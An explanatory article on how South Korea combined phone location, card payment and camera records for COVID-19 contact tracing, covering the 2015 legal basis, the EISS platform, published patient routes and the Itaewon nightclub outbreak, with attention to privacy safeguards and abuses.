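# Combining camera footage, phone location and payment records to trace infected people: how the systems worked and how they were controlled

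## Contact tracing and its data sources before COVID-19

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected and the source of that person's own infection. Health authorities have traditionally interviewed patients and then contacted everyone the patients named. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a few governments, including South Korea, Israel and China, also used records collected for other purposes, such as mobile-network logs, card payments and surveillance footage. South Korea could do so quickly because it had changed its law in 2015, during an outbreak of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease.

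### From interview to quarantine

*Contact Transmission of COVID-19 in South Korea*, written in early 2020 by the COVID-19 National Emergency Response Center's epidemiology team (2020), describes the routine used in the country's first COVID-19 investigations. Investigators first ask the patient and the patient's acquaintances where the patient went after falling ill, and check the answers against records. They estimate the risk of exposure at each place based on how the disease spreads, the patient's condition and the surroundings. They then sort the people who were there into close and casual contacts. Contacts either have their movement restricted, such as by quarantine or home isolation, or are monitored for symptoms for a period. South Korean health staff also tested traced contacts at once, according to *New framework to assess tracing and testing based on South Korea's response*.

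Forward tracing looks for people who met the patient while the patient was infectious, while backward tracing searches the days before the illness for whoever infected the patient. Backward tracing can uncover whole clusters that forward tracing missed. *New framework to assess tracing and testing* notes that it is also harder, because it relies mainly on what the patient reports.

Most contacts of infected people do not have the disease. *Contact Tracing during Coronavirus Disease Outbreak, South Korea, 2020* covers 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients from the first ten weeks of the epidemic, or about ten contacts per patient. COVID-19 was found in 11.8% of those who shared a household with the patient and 1.9% of the 48,481 who did not. So even when tracing starts from a known patient and a known meeting, about fifty people outside the household are traced for each infection found among them.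 Methods that trace people more broadly should be compared with that figure.

Interviews are error-prone because people forget where they were ten days ago and cannot name strangers who sat near them. Some patients also withhold information. *Genomic investigation of the coronavirus disease-2019 outbreak in the Republic of Korea* describes the questionnaires as prone to human error and often met with resistance over privacy, and proposes comparing virus genomes as a further check on who infected whom. The emergency centre's team also cites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour an account that fits existing beliefs.

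Interviews also take time, and contacts may infect others while tracers reconstruct an infected person's route. *Standardising policy and technology responses in the immediate aftermath of a pandemic* cites earlier work by Eames and Keeling for the point that airborne outbreaks demand much faster tracing than past practice achieved. Once infections spread faster than tracers can follow them, containment needs other measures as well.

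### What each record shows and how it errs

South Korea's investigators used records to check interviews and fill gaps in them. The table below summarises the emergency centre team's list of purposes and limits.

| Record | What investigators learn from it | Where it fails | Agency responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and pharmacy records | When symptoms began; which clinics the patient visited while infectious | Slow to review; a visit for a different illness reveals nothing about onset | The two national health-insurance bodies |
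| Phone location | Whether the patient's account holds up; places the patient forgot | Imprecise; wrong if the phone belongs to, or travels with, someone else; slow when diagnosis comes long after onset | National Police Agency |
| Card transactions | The exact premises, and so where to look for contacts | Misses purchases on another person's card; mixes in other people's purchases on the patient's card | Financial Services Commission |
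| Camera footage | Whether the patient wore a mask or coughed; how exposed a crowd of strangers was | Long hours of viewing; blind spots; premises with no camera inside | National Police Agency |

Medical records contain little about where a patient went, but they help contact tracers establish when symptoms began and therefore which days of the other records to check.

The team's list labels its phone data "GPS", but the text attributes the positions to cellular networks and gives this as the reason for their imprecision. That description is closer to base station records, which show which mobile-network antenna a phone connected to and when. A phone that is switched on makes these connections even when its owner isn't using it. With true GPS, the handset calculates its own position from satellite signals, often to within tens of metres outdoors but less reliably indoors. The position is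 held on the phone or by an app's operator, so a health authority normally needs the user's cooperation to get it.

A base station record shows only that a phone was somewhere in an antenna's coverage area. Justin Fendos, a cell biologist at Dongseo University in Busan who followed the Korean response, puts the accuracy at a few hundred metres in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *COVID-19 Contact Tracing*, and at a kilometre or less in Brookings' *How surveillance technology powered South Korea's COVID-19 response*. Either is accurate enough to test someone's claim that they stayed at home in another district, but not to distinguish a restaurant from the flats above it. A phone also connects to the antenna with the strongest signal, which is not always the nearest one, so a log can include places the phone's owner never went near.

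Card payments have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They record the shop and the minute of each purchase but not where the customer went between purchases, and cash purchases leave no record. Transit cards, which the team's table omits, fill some of these gaps. South Koreans mostly pay for buses and subways without cash, as Fendos points out, so the card record can show which services a patient took, though not who stood beside them.

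Phone, card and camera records are each of little use alone, so data fusion joins these separate sources into one timeline for one person. Suppose a patient remembers eating out on a Tuesday but not where. Base station records place the phone in one district from 6:30 to 8:00, and a card payment at 7:50 identifies the restaurant. The restaurant's camera footage shows when the patient came in, which table the party took and who sat close by without a mask. In March 2020, a government platform called the Epidemic Investigation Support System (EISS) began joining the phone and card records in such timelines automatically.

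Combining records reveals some errors. If a patient has lent out a bank card, the phone and card records will show different locations, and an investigator will notice. But this works only when the errors in each source are independent. If a teenager carries a parent's phone and pays with the same parent's card, the two records will match, but both will be attributed to the parent. Despite its faults, an interview remains the easiest way to find this out.

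The search described so far is a patient trace, which covers one confirmed patient's records over a limited number of past days. In a base-station sweep, the authority instead asks for every phone that connected near one place during a set period. Both searches use the same log, but almost all the people found in a sweep have neither been diagnosed nor been named by a patient.

### Three jobs that go by the name of AI

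Accounts of pandemic tracing often credit "AI" without saying which of three quite different jobs the software did. Software fails in different ways at each job.

Location traces need cleaning because a raw log may show a phone at two antennas several kilometres apart within the same minute. A program can calculate the implied speed, discard the impossible jump and group the remaining records into stays and journeys. It can mistakenly delete a real visit or keep a false one, but a patient who sees the result can usually point out the error.

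Video search software looks for one person, by face or clothing, in footage from many cameras. Its appeal is that it reduces viewing time, which the table above shows is the main burden of using camera evidence. A false match is more serious than a stray antenna in phone location data, because it can put an uninvolved person on a patient's route, and that person may not know that a search took place.

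Risk ranking orders people, places or medical records by estimated infection risk, so that limited staff can check those at highest risk first. It does not require reconstructing anyone's movements. A bad ranking puts infected people low on the list, and where officials base restrictions on the score, it also confines healthy people.

The emergency centre's team mentions no software of these kinds in early 2020. In the Brookings article, Fendos argues that South Korea's tools were available in any technologically advanced country and that South Korea stood out for its political willingness to use them. That seems right about the technology, but it gives too little weight to South Korea's statute, which had no equivalent in most other democracies.

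### MERS and the 2015 amendment

South Korea confirmed its first MERS patient on 20 May 2015. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA, called KCDC until September 2020) followed guidelines written in 2014. These defined a close contact as someone who had touched a confirmed or suspected patient, or had stayed within two metres of one for more than an hour in the same space. *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea* reports that the agency quarantined sixteen medical staff under this definition. In *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2015) later counted 742 people who had been in contact with the patient. The patient had visited four medical facilities between the first symptoms on 11 May and admission to the National Medical Center on 20 May.

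At Pyeongtaek St. Mary's Hospital, 36 people caught the virus. Investigators there used camera footage and visit records from the health-insurance system, according to *Epidemiologic features of the first MERS outbreak in Korea*. In Daejeon, staff reviewed a hospital's recordings to estimate how many people the outbreak's sixteenth patient had met before being isolated, according to *Hospital Outbreaks of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, Daejeon, South Korea, 2015*. By the end of the year, 186 people had fallen ill and 38 had died in the whole outbreak.

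Moon (2021), in *Preparing for the Pandemic*, a case study from the KDI School of Public Policy and Management in South Korea, blames a shortage of investigators and a lack of legal authority. The country had 34 epidemiological investigators. In Moon's account, it had no legal basis for tracing patients' movements or publishing where they had been, and hospitals that feared for their reputation and income seldom cooperated. Investigators nevertheless did some tracing, including in Pyeongtaek and Daejeon. *Infectious disease-related laws* (2017) instead says the problem was that the authorities enforced many measures that the law did not authorise.

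The government's secrecy about which hospitals were affected also did harm by letting rumours spread, including one that people were catching MERS on the subway. On 7 June it relented and named 24 hospitals where patients had been, according to a news digest by People's Solidarity for Social Progress (2015), a South Korean campaign group.

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 25 June, five weeks after the first confirmed case. News coverage focused on the penalties. Medical Xpress' *South Korea passes new law to curb MERS outbreak* (2015) led with jail sentences for people who defied anti-infection measures, and reported up to two years in prison for lying to investigators. The provisions that mattered most in 2020 were Article 76-2, on obtaining data, and Article 34-2, on publishing it. The *Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act* (2020), or Infectious Disease Act for short,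 marks both as new on 6 July 2015.

Article 76-2 works through two channels. Under its first paragraph the health minister or the head of the KDCA may ask public bodies, medical institutions, companies and individuals for a person's name, resident registration number, address and phone number, for prescriptions and medical records, and for immigration records. Whoever receives the request must comply. The paragraph ends with a catch-all for other information on movements, which it leaves to presidential decree. That is where cards and cameras come in. Article 32-2 of the *Enforcement Decree of the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act* (2020), in wording that dates from 2018 at the latest, lists credit, debit and prepaid card statements, transit-card statements and camera images. (The emergency centre's team cite this list as part of the Act itself. It is in the decree, which a government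 can change without a vote in parliament.)

The second paragraph sets out a separate procedure for phone location. The minister, a mayor, a provincial governor or the head of a local district asks the police, and the police ask the phone company, which must comply unless it has good cause not to. Refusal can bring up to a year in prison. The paragraph applies "notwithstanding" Article 15 of the location-information law and Article 3 of the law on the secrecy of communications, which would otherwise require the person's consent or a court's warrant. The March 2020 wording covers patients and "persons suspected of contracting an infectious disease", which includes anyone whom officials merely suspect of having met a patient. The article does not require a judge's approval or limit how many days of location data officials may request.

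As safeguards, the law requires officials to notify people whose data they have collected. Bodies that receive data from the ministry may use it only for infectious-disease work and must destroy it "without delay" when that work is done, or face up to two years in prison. The paragraph that imposes this duty does not mention the ministry's own copy or set a date by which the work counts as finished.

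Article 34-2 replaced the secrecy of May 2015 with mandatory disclosure. Once a disease alert reaches the "caution" level, the minister must promptly publish patients' movement paths, means of transport, treatment institutions and contacts. The law gave no right to object to the published information until March 2020, by which time published routes were already causing disputes.

Courts and rights bodies commonly judge powers like these by a proportionality test. A measure must serve a legitimate aim, work at least to some degree, and be the least intrusive measure that would work, and its benefit must outweigh the harm to people's rights. Nobody seriously disputes that stopping an epidemic is a legitimate aim, so arguments about tracing are about the other three requirements. These depend heavily on evidence: how many infections the authorities found through the data, how many of those they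 would have found through interviews anyway, and how many uninfected people's records they opened.

South Korea had little such evidence when COVID-19 arrived, but it had more staff, with 134 investigators by February 2020, and the law was already in place. On 14 February it had 28 confirmed patients, and the KDCA was using methods on all of them that it had used only to a limited extent against MERS. The emergency centre's team wrote that how well those methods would work with many patients at once should be evaluated after the outbreak was under control.

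## March 2020: how South Korea joined phone and card records

South Korea's count of confirmed patients rose from 28 in mid-February 2020 to 10,046 on 7 April. *Nationwide Results of COVID-19 Contact Tracing in South Korea* (Lee, Yuh and colleagues, 2020) excludes 7,493 of them from its analysis because infection in and around the city of Daegu had spread too widely for officials to investigate each case. About three in four patients therefore did not go through the routine of interviews, records and contact lists that the KDCA had applied to everyone in mid-February.

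The government could cut paperwork much sooner than it could train more investigators, which takes months. EISS, which went live on 26 March, moved the existing requests for phone and card records onto one platform and automated part of the analysis. The legal power to demand those records came from the 2015 amendment.

### Letters, emails and maps drawn by hand

Before EISS, the KDCA sent the police an official letter asking for a patient's phone records, the police sent another to the phone company, and the reply came back through the police. Card records were requested in a similar way through the Credit Finance Association, the card companies' trade body. The process could take up to three days, according to *The Republic of Korea's Digital Tools for Fighting COVID-19*, a case study for the Inter-American Development Bank (Tejerina, Lee and Kang, 2024). The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure,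 and Transport (2020) counted 28 organisations that had dealt with each other by letter and telephone. The police, the association, three phone companies and 22 card companies make 27, so the 28th was presumably the KDCA.

Some of the data was sent by email. Messages that arrived at night or at the weekend could sit unread, and each emailed file added to the risk of a leak.

When the files arrived, an investigator grouped the long list of times and coordinates into places, worked out how long the patient had stayed at each, deleted points that made no sense and plotted the rest on a map. The system's developers estimated that this analysis took about 24 hours per patient, and that obtaining and analysing the data took 24 to 48 hours in total.

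### A city-planning platform converted in a month

The land ministry already had software for pooling records from many organisations, called the City Data Hub, which took in data in many formats and stored them in a common one. It was the central product of a research programme on "smart cities" that the ministry had run since 2018. In smart cities, local governments combine data on areas such as traffic, energy and pollution. *COVID-19 Smart Management System (SMS) in Korea* (2020), a presentation by KAIA, the government agency that managed the programme, gives the budget as about US$120 million over five years.

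Daegu was one of the hub's two test cities, with a trial planned for 2020 and 2021. The outbreak there ended the trial, and the project's directors suggested using the software for contact tracing instead. According to KAIA, the ministry made the proposal on 26 February and had a prototype on 1 March. Official development began on 9 March, and the ministries announced a pilot on 11 March (Jo, *Utilizing 'Smart City' Technology for COVID-19 Epidemiological Investigations*, Asia Economy, 2020). The pilot ran from 16 to 25 March, after which the land ministry handed the system to the KDCA.

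*City Data Hub* (2020) reports that the KDCA gave the platform's engineers only three weeks to launch the service. They could meet that deadline because the hub already had modules for receiving, storing and analysing data, and it ran on a cloud service where they could add computing power as cases rose. South Korean government offices keep their internal network separate from the internet, so connecting about two dozen private companies to a KDCA server would have been awkward. The engineers therefore used a commercial cloud that already had a government security certificate.

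The short deadline did leave one lasting mark on the design, which was that the companies supplied their data as Excel files.

### One request from start to finish

According to KAIA, a health official first interviewed the patient, gave notice that the authorities would collect data, and judged whether the records were needed. They were usually needed because the date of infection was uncertain or the patient's memory was poor.

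By May that judgement was apparently sparing few people. Officials told Reuters, whose report appears as Dawn's *How South Korea turned an urban planning system into a virus tracking* (2020), that they entered data on almost every confirmed patient, so that they could compare cases and look for likely hotspots. Patients had no right to refuse. (Tejerina and colleagues describe the tracing as subject to consent, which fits neither the Infectious Disease Act nor what the officials told Reuters.)

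The KDCA then entered the patient in EISS under the case number it had assigned. An investigator from the KDCA or a local government logged in and requested that patient's records. The request could go back at most 14 days, which officials took as the incubation period of COVID-19.

Requests for phone data went to the police, who approved them and passed them to the three network operators, SK Telecom, KT and LG U+. These operators also held the connection records for customers of smaller phone brands, because those brands rent capacity on their networks. Requests for card data went to the Credit Finance Association, which first found out which cards the patient held and then requested the records from the companies that had issued them. At each stage EISS alerted the person who had to act next, often by text message.

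The companies searched their own databases by name, phone number or card number. The phone operators' files gave the time of each connection and the antenna's latitude and longitude. The card companies' files gave the name and address of each shop. Some companies automated the search, while others had employees run it and fill in the spreadsheet. *City Data Hub* says the file method "inevitably involves human intervention", because the companies' security rules covered the files inside their own systems. The engineers expected direct links between computers to replace the uploads towards the end of 2020.

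When requests were made by letter, the companies' records of a patient's movements went through the police on their way back to the KDCA. With EISS, the companies uploaded their files directly to the system for the investigator. According to KAIA, the police could see only what they themselves had entered.

EISS checked each file and loaded its records. After it loaded the last record, an automatic signal started the cleaning. The platform stored the cleaned trace separately from the raw one, so removing a point from the cleaned trace did not erase the original record.

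The investigator could now view the patient's movements on a map, day by day. Clicking on a point showed its date and the length of stay, and each point was labeled as coming from the phone or a card. The investigator then asked the patient about gaps and longer stays, added or removed points, and marked the route as final. Local governments published parts of the finished routes, which soon caused problems.

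Finished routes also went into a shared database. Every night, EISS compared all patients' routes by place and time and graded each location by how many routes overlapped there. It ran the comparison as a single overnight batch because the calculation could slow the system for daytime users. In the morning, an investigator could click on a hotspot and see which patients' routes had crossed there. A separate diagram showed who had infected whom, and where, as far as investigators had established it.

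Two patients whose phones used the same antenna at the same hour may have shared a karaoke room or been in separate buildings several hundred metres apart. Busy places also produce many overlaps by chance. So investigators still needed an interview, a card payment or camera footage to tell a likely infection from a coincidence.

### Removing impossible journeys

The developers estimated that a patient's phone contacted the network about 2,000 times a day, or once every 43 seconds, which makes 28,000 contacts over the 14-day limit. The KDCA told Reuters that there were usually more than 10,000 points per patient for the same period. *City Data Hub* gives a far higher figure of 30,000 to 60,000 records per person per day, or up to 840,000 in 14 days. That figure describes the operators' raw files, which contained duplicates, so the lower figures may refer to what was left after some filtering,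 though this is a guess. Even at the lowest figure, checking every point by eye would be slow.

Many of the points were also wrong. For example, a phone in a fast car or train may lose its connection or connect to an antenna far from the road or track. Investigators used to find and delete these points themselves.

Suppose a patient's phone appears at antenna A at 13:00, at antenna B, 15 kilometres away, at 13:02, and at A again at 13:04. To reach B in two minutes, the phone would have had to travel at

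15 km ÷ (2/60) h = 450 km/h.

South Korea's high-speed trains run at about 300 km/h, so the patient cannot have made this trip. The software drops B and places the phone near A the whole time, in this example from 12:50 to 13:40. The patient's card record shows a payment at 13:36 in a noodle shop within range of A, which gives the investigator an address and a manager to call. Phone and card records both include the time of the event, so EISS could match them by time without further correction.

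A speed limit catches only the larger errors. If B had been 4 kilometres away, the implied speed would have been 120 km/h, which is normal on a motorway, so a rule based on speed alone would have kept a detour that never happened. The same rule could also delete a real journey. A train at 300 km/h covers 10 kilometres in two minutes, but if the phone used an antenna one kilometre behind the train at the start and a different antenna one kilometre ahead of it at the end, the records would show 12 kilometres and 360 km/h. The developers' description of the method includes travel time and speed but no cut-off or error rate, so it is hard to say how often EISS made either mistake.

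The software also used length of stay to separate visits from journeys. A phone that used an antenna for 90 seconds, and used others along a bus route before and after, was probably passing through. Fifty minutes in one place suggested a meal, a meeting or a shift at work, where the patient may have infected others. EISS marked such stays for the investigator to ask about. This method can mistake a traffic jam for a visit, and it will miss a two-minute stop to buy cigarettes unless the person pays by card.

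The developers say they used AI to deal with the wrong points. They do not name a model, and fairly simple rules could do what they describe. *City Data Hub* mentions only filtering out duplicates and outliers. The underlying platform supported machine learning, which the engineers used in a separate project to predict how full car parks would be. The EISS software cleaned traces, estimated stays and counted overlaps between patients, while investigators decided whether a route was right and who counted as a close contact.

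The original EISS gave investigators places and times for people who had tested positive. It held no record of the person at the next table unless that person had tested positive too, so investigators still had to find out who else had been there. Tejerina and colleagues credit the system with identifying close contacts, which was true only in the sense that it showed investigators where to look.

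### How precisely the records placed a patient

About 81% of South Korean mobile subscriptions used 4G in March 2020. According to the operators' coverage maps, a 4G antenna had a range of 200 to 300 metres in cities and 2 to 2.5 kilometres in suburbs. A circle with a radius of 250 metres covers about 0.2 square kilometres, or many city blocks, while one with a radius of 2.25 kilometres covers about 16 square kilometres. Newer 5G antennas in Seoul reached only 80 to 100 metres, but 7% of subscriptions used them.

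Korean legal scholars have given a finer estimate for city centres, noting that base stations in the busiest parts of Seoul stand 50 to 100 metres apart. They consider this close enough to identify people who had stayed near a patient, but accept that an antenna's coverage can include too many people.

These two estimates measure different things, since an antenna can reach well past the next one. Close spacing makes a location more precise only if the phone uses the nearest antenna, and often it doesn't. A phone also normally connects to only one operator's network, so if the 50 to 100 metres is the spacing for all three operators' antennas together, the antennas any one customer can use are further apart. Combining signals from several antennas was technically possible and would have given a better position, but the authorities did not collect such data. The 200 to 300 metre estimate therefore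 seems the safer guide for most patients in cities.

Tracers relied heavily on card records to narrow a neighbourhood down to an address. Gong, Moon and Jung (2022), in *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*, surveyed 190 tracers between July and September 2021. Card records were rated the most useful source, with 86.3% of respondents rating them positively, against 68.9% for statements from patients or venue managers. They were also the source tracers most often checked first after the interview. Phone location and camera footage scored 80.5%, but the survey treated them as a single item, so it does not show how useful phone data were alone. Only about a tenth of the country's tracers replied, and most of those worked in the capital area, where antennas are dense and card terminals are widespread.

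According to the same survey paper, card records miss people when a group eats together, because usually one person pays. Software can't identify the others from the card data, so the tracer has to call the person who paid and ask who else was there.

### Camera footage stayed outside the system

Many descriptions of EISS list camera footage among its inputs. *Epidemiological Investigation Rapid Support System*, a page from WeGO, an international association of cities, lists security cameras and car navigation systems. Tejerina and colleagues also name cameras in their summary of the platform.

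The officials Reuters interviewed in May 2020 gave a different account. They said the developers had considered adding surveillance footage and face recognition but decided against both because of privacy concerns. EISS did not store footage or have access to it. Investigators still used camera footage widely, obtaining recordings from the places on a patient's route and watching them.

*Detecting mpox infection in the early epidemic* (2023) describes how investigators used the same approach two years later to trace the contacts of a patient with mpox, a viral disease that spreads through close contact. EISS, which by then also covered mpox, supplied the patient's phone, card and medical-visit records. The investigators compared these with the interviews to choose which places to examine, then reviewed the camera footage from those places and spoke to the staff.

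Keeping camera footage separate limited whose movements investigators could see, since a restaurant's recording shows everyone in the room while a card record concerns the patient. Investigators had to choose a place and time before viewing any footage, so they could not use EISS to search a whole city's cameras for one face. Some South Korean authorities later tried to automate video search in other projects.

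### What the "10 minutes" measured

The best-known claim about EISS is that it cut a day's work to ten minutes. The figure was circulating before the system went live. Moon Jiwon, in *Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport, Ministry of Science and ICT* (2020), an Asia Economy report on the ministries' announcement of 25 March, gives it as what the ministries expected. The pilot was in its last day by then, so the ministries may have had some timings from it. Later accounts give the figure as a result, and they do not all apply it to the same task.

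| Account | Before EISS | With EISS | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jiwon, March 2020 | More than a day on average | Within 10 minutes (expected) | Working out the patient's route |
| KAIA, April 2020 | 24 hours | Less than 10 minutes | Completing the data analysis |
| Dawn, May 2020 | Two to three days | Less than an hour | Requesting and gathering the data |
| Tejerina and colleagues, 2024 | Up to three days | 10 minutes | Requesting and obtaining the data |

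The developers compared about 24 hours of manual analysis by an investigator with less than ten minutes of automatic analysis. The ten minutes therefore covered the work done after the data arrived, when software cleaned the trace and drew the map. Police approval, the search at each company and the upload all came earlier, and each depended on someone being at work and answering an alert.

Tejerina and colleagues compared the old time for the whole exchange of documents with the new time for the analysis alone, which makes the improvement look much larger than it was. The comparison in Dawn is fairer because both figures include the request, but even there officials said only that the system "can" bring the time below an hour.

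All these figures appear to come from the agencies that built or ran EISS, and none is accompanied by a range or the number of cases timed. Moon Jiwon reported in *Confirmed Case Movement Analysis '24 Hours → 10 Minutes'* (2020) that in May 2020 the land ministry chose the system, its own project, as one of its five best examples of innovation for the first quarter.

Two cases from that month show how much the speed of tracing varied. When a man in Seoul tested positive after a night out in the Itaewon district, officials used EISS to confirm his movements within minutes, including visits to five bars and clubs. Around the same time, a 25-year-old in Incheon, just west of Seoul, told tracers that he had no job. City officials wanted to check this, but registering him in EISS was taking too long, so they requested his phone location from the police in the old way. The location data showed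 that he taught at a private academy. Tracing and testing there found at least 30 more infections, including students and their parents.

Cutting the analysis from two or three days to an hour would still be a large gain. The difference between ten minutes and forty mattered much less, because investigators then had to interview the patient again, contact the venues and get people tested. The labour saved was probably more important than the minutes, because an investigator who no longer spent a day sorting coordinates could take on another patient. However, EISS arrived too late to help with most of the Daegu outbreak. Tejerina and colleagues accept that nobody can separate the digital tools' effect on the epidemic from the effect of everything else South Korea did.

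### Who could see the data, and whose data they could see

EISS held records of where thousands of patients had been and what they had bought, so it had to be protected from outsiders and from its own users. Investigators connected through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection closed to the public, and logged in with a password and a one-time code. The developers encrypted the whole database and put it behind a firewall and an intrusion detector. Security testers carried out mock attacks before the launch, and the developers say the system withstood them.

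KAIA adds that only tracers at the KDCA and in local government could see patients' personal data and the analysis. Phone and card companies could see only the records they had supplied, and other ministries could see nothing. The land ministry gave up its temporary access from the pilot. KAIA says that officials would anonymise all personal information, but this can only apply to what they published, because an investigator who has to ring a patient about a 50-minute stay must know who the patient is.

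EISS recorded every action in a log, a clear improvement on letters and emails, which leave little trace of who has read them. But someone has to check the log to find misuse, and neither KAIA nor the developers name anyone outside the health authorities with that job. The police and the Credit Finance Association, neither of which is a court, had to approve requests. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that the lack of judicial oversight left the system open to abuse. The KDCA declined to tell Reuters how many people's data it had collected.

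The case number was the main limit on whose records investigators could open. EISS returned tracking data only for patients to whom the KDCA had given a number. An investigator could not look up a neighbour unless the neighbour had tested positive or someone at the KDCA had created a false case. This was stricter than the Infectious Disease Act, which also allowed the authorities to request the location of people they only suspected of having been exposed. According to KAIA's presentation, however, the platform could also collect data on "highly suspected" cases, which is broader than what the developers described.

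As the Incheon case showed, tracers could not get a patient's data until the KDCA had registered the patient. After complaints about such delays, the system's managers let local agencies register patients themselves. This removed the delay, but it also allowed the agency requesting the records to open the case that entitled it to them.

The developers say EISS is not a system for surveilling large numbers of unspecified people. That is a fair description of the version launched in March 2020, because every request began with one named patient and covered no more than 14 days, and the hotspot map used only patients' routes.

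The claim became harder to defend as the government added data. In June 2020 it planned to connect EISS to hospital-visit records and to the new electronic entry logs at clubs and other high-risk venues, according to Asia Economy's *[COVID-19 Resurgence] Confirmed Case Movements to Be Investigated Down to Building Level* (2020). Visitors showed a QR code on their phone at the door, so the logs covered everyone who came in, nearly all of them uninfected. Gong and colleagues describe the safeguards. The company that issued the code kept the visitor's name and number, a public body kept the venue and time, and the health authorities combined the two only after a case at that venue. Both parts were erased after four weeks. Even so, one patient's visit to a nightclub could now give investigators the names of all its customers.

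The case-number rule also protected people only from requests made through EISS. In May 2020 the authorities used a base-station sweep to find people who had been near the Itaewon clubs. They searched by place, so there was no patient's case number to enter.

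## Spring 2020: published patient routes and the Itaewon phone sweep

Local governments were publishing the movements of confirmed patients weeks before EISS went live. Article 34-2 of the Infectious Disease Act required disclosure but set no limit on the detail. Each authority decided how much to reveal, and practice varied a good deal between districts.

### What a route notice contained

A city or district usually posted the route on its website as plain text or a table and sent an alert to phones in the area. The alerts used cell broadcast, which, according to UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, sends one message to every phone in a chosen area regardless of subscription. Officials needed no list of phone numbers, so a notice about one patient could reach everybody living nearby.

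Alerts typically linked to a fuller log. According to *Digital dilemmas in the (post-)pandemic state* (Yoon, 2021), the authorities disclosed patients' ages, sexes, neighbourhoods, workplace locations and movements, in some cases timed to the minute. Some notices added an occupation or part of the patient's name.

Readers could work out who a patient was without a full name. In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 20,000 people, about 10,000 are women, and perhaps one in 60 of those is 52 years old, which leaves around 170. Very few of them will also work in a particular office district and visit a particular gym on Thursday evenings. A colleague who had noticed the patient's absence from work would need even fewer details. Members of the public identified some patients in this way and ridiculed them, and the routes exposed private details that had nothing to do with infection. Restaurants and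 shops named in the notices often suddenly lost their customers.

Publishing patients' routes could reach people whom tracers had no means of finding. Someone who had sat in the same restaurant as a patient could read the notice and get tested. These readers needed to know the place and time, but hardly ever the patient's age or employer.

On 9 March 2020, the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, called the disclosures excessive and warned that they could bring public contempt on patients. It cited a survey in which people feared public exposure and stigma more than the illness itself. The commission also argued that people who expect a positive test to lead to public exposure may avoid testing or keep quiet about where they have been. Notices meant to find contacts could therefore lead the authorities to miss infected people. The commission recommended that officials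 publish the places patients had visited in aggregate, rather than each person's itinerary.

### Four corrections in seven months

The KDCA sent local governments its first guidelines five days later, on 14 March. These limited the published route to the period from one day before symptoms began until the patient's isolation, and to places where the patient could plausibly have infected someone, judging by symptoms, the length of the visit and whether people wore masks. Local governments had to leave out home addresses and the names of workplaces.

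On 12 April the KDCA moved the starting point of published routes back to two days before symptoms began, which made the routes slightly longer. It also required authorities to take each route down 14 days after the patient's last contact with another person, and to say which premises they had disinfected. Copies spread quickly through social media, and deleting the original did little to remove them, so data-protection officials had to send takedown notices to the companies hosting them.

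The third version, of 30 June, came after the Itaewon nightclub outbreak and went much further. Authorities were to stop publishing a timeline for each patient and instead publish a list of premises, giving the area, type of business, name, address, time of exposure and whether disinfection was complete. A reader could still learn that an infected person had been in a certain café on Tuesday evening, but could no longer connect that visit to the same person's gym and office. If tracers had already identified every close contact at a place, officials were to leave it off the list, since nobody remained to be warned and the business would be spared the publicity. The KDCA adopted the commission's March recommendation almost four months after it was made.

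An amendment to the Infectious Disease Act on 29 September put part of this into law. It barred the publication of sex, age and other information unrelated to preventing disease. The accompanying decree gives names and detailed addresses as examples of such information.

Legal scholars disagree about the months before that. Gyooho Lee, in *Legitimacy and Constitutionality of Contact Tracing in Pandemic*, argues that publishing routes was constitutional even though the Act did not specify what the KDCA's guidelines should contain, because the effects of a new disease are hard to foresee and the response has to be fast. This defence is reasonable for February 2020 but weaker for the summer, because by then the KDCA had decided that a list of places was enough. *An Analysis of South Korea's COVID-19 Response Strategy Using Schauer's Values* (2025) finds that officials were handling disclosures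 significantly better by 2021 but still had no standard procedure for deciding what to disclose.

### From the clubs' reopening to the first phone calls

Seoul's nightclubs, closed under social-distancing rules, reopened on 30 April 2020 for a holiday that ran until 5 May. Young adults came from across the country to Itaewon, a central district with several well-known clubs. *Coronavirus Disease Exposure and Spread from Nightclubs, South Korea* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), written largely by city health officials, dates the first confirmed cases among the clubs' customers to 6 May.

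The next day a national newspaper reported that a patient had visited a "gay club", and other outlets followed. In *코로나19와 성소수자 혐오, 낙인*, a presentation on COVID-19 and the stigma attached to sexual minorities, the rights lawyer Park (박) reports that local governments then tried to obtain lists of sexual minorities. Park adds that notices about the Itaewon patients gave their sex, age and area of residence, and that news outlets and others supplied the names of their employers. Two months earlier, the KDCA had told authorities to leave workplace names out of their notices, but that guideline was for local governments and did not restrict reporters.

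A man who had been to one of these clubs could therefore expect his family and employer to learn where he had spent the evening if he tested positive. Kang and colleagues note that many gay South Koreans hide their sexuality because of discrimination. Many in the LGBTQ community felt singled out by the tracing, according to *South Korea's coronavirus contact tracing puts LGBTQ community under surveillance, critics say* (Strother, 2020).

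Seoul closed all its nightclubs indefinitely on 9 May. The same day, staff of Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, began contacting everyone on a list of club visitors. The list had 7,222 entries, or 5,517 people after staff removed duplicates, according to Asia Economy's *Yongsan-gu Completes Full Survey of Visitors to Itaewon Clubs*. The district counted 3,535 people (64%) as informed. It could not contact the other 1,982 because their contact details were false.

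The 64% overstates how many people staff had spoken to. Asia Economy's *'Contact Lost' Itaewon Visitor Tracking, Mobilizing Cell Phones and CCTV (Update)* shows that staff had spoken by phone to 2,405 people, or 44% of the list, and had only sent a message to another 1,130 who had not answered. In another count, probably from a slightly earlier stage of the same work, investigators had reached a similar share by phone, 2,032 of 4,961 listed visitors (41%).

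The lists were handwritten, and some visitors had given false names or numbers because they feared being identified. Asia Economy's *Seodaemun-gu, Tracing All Visitors to the Emotional Pub Visited by Confirmed Cases* reports that Moon Seok-jin, the mayor of nearby Seodaemun district, also complained that groups often wrote down only one person's details. He added that card and location data still took a long time to arrive.

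### Anonymous testing

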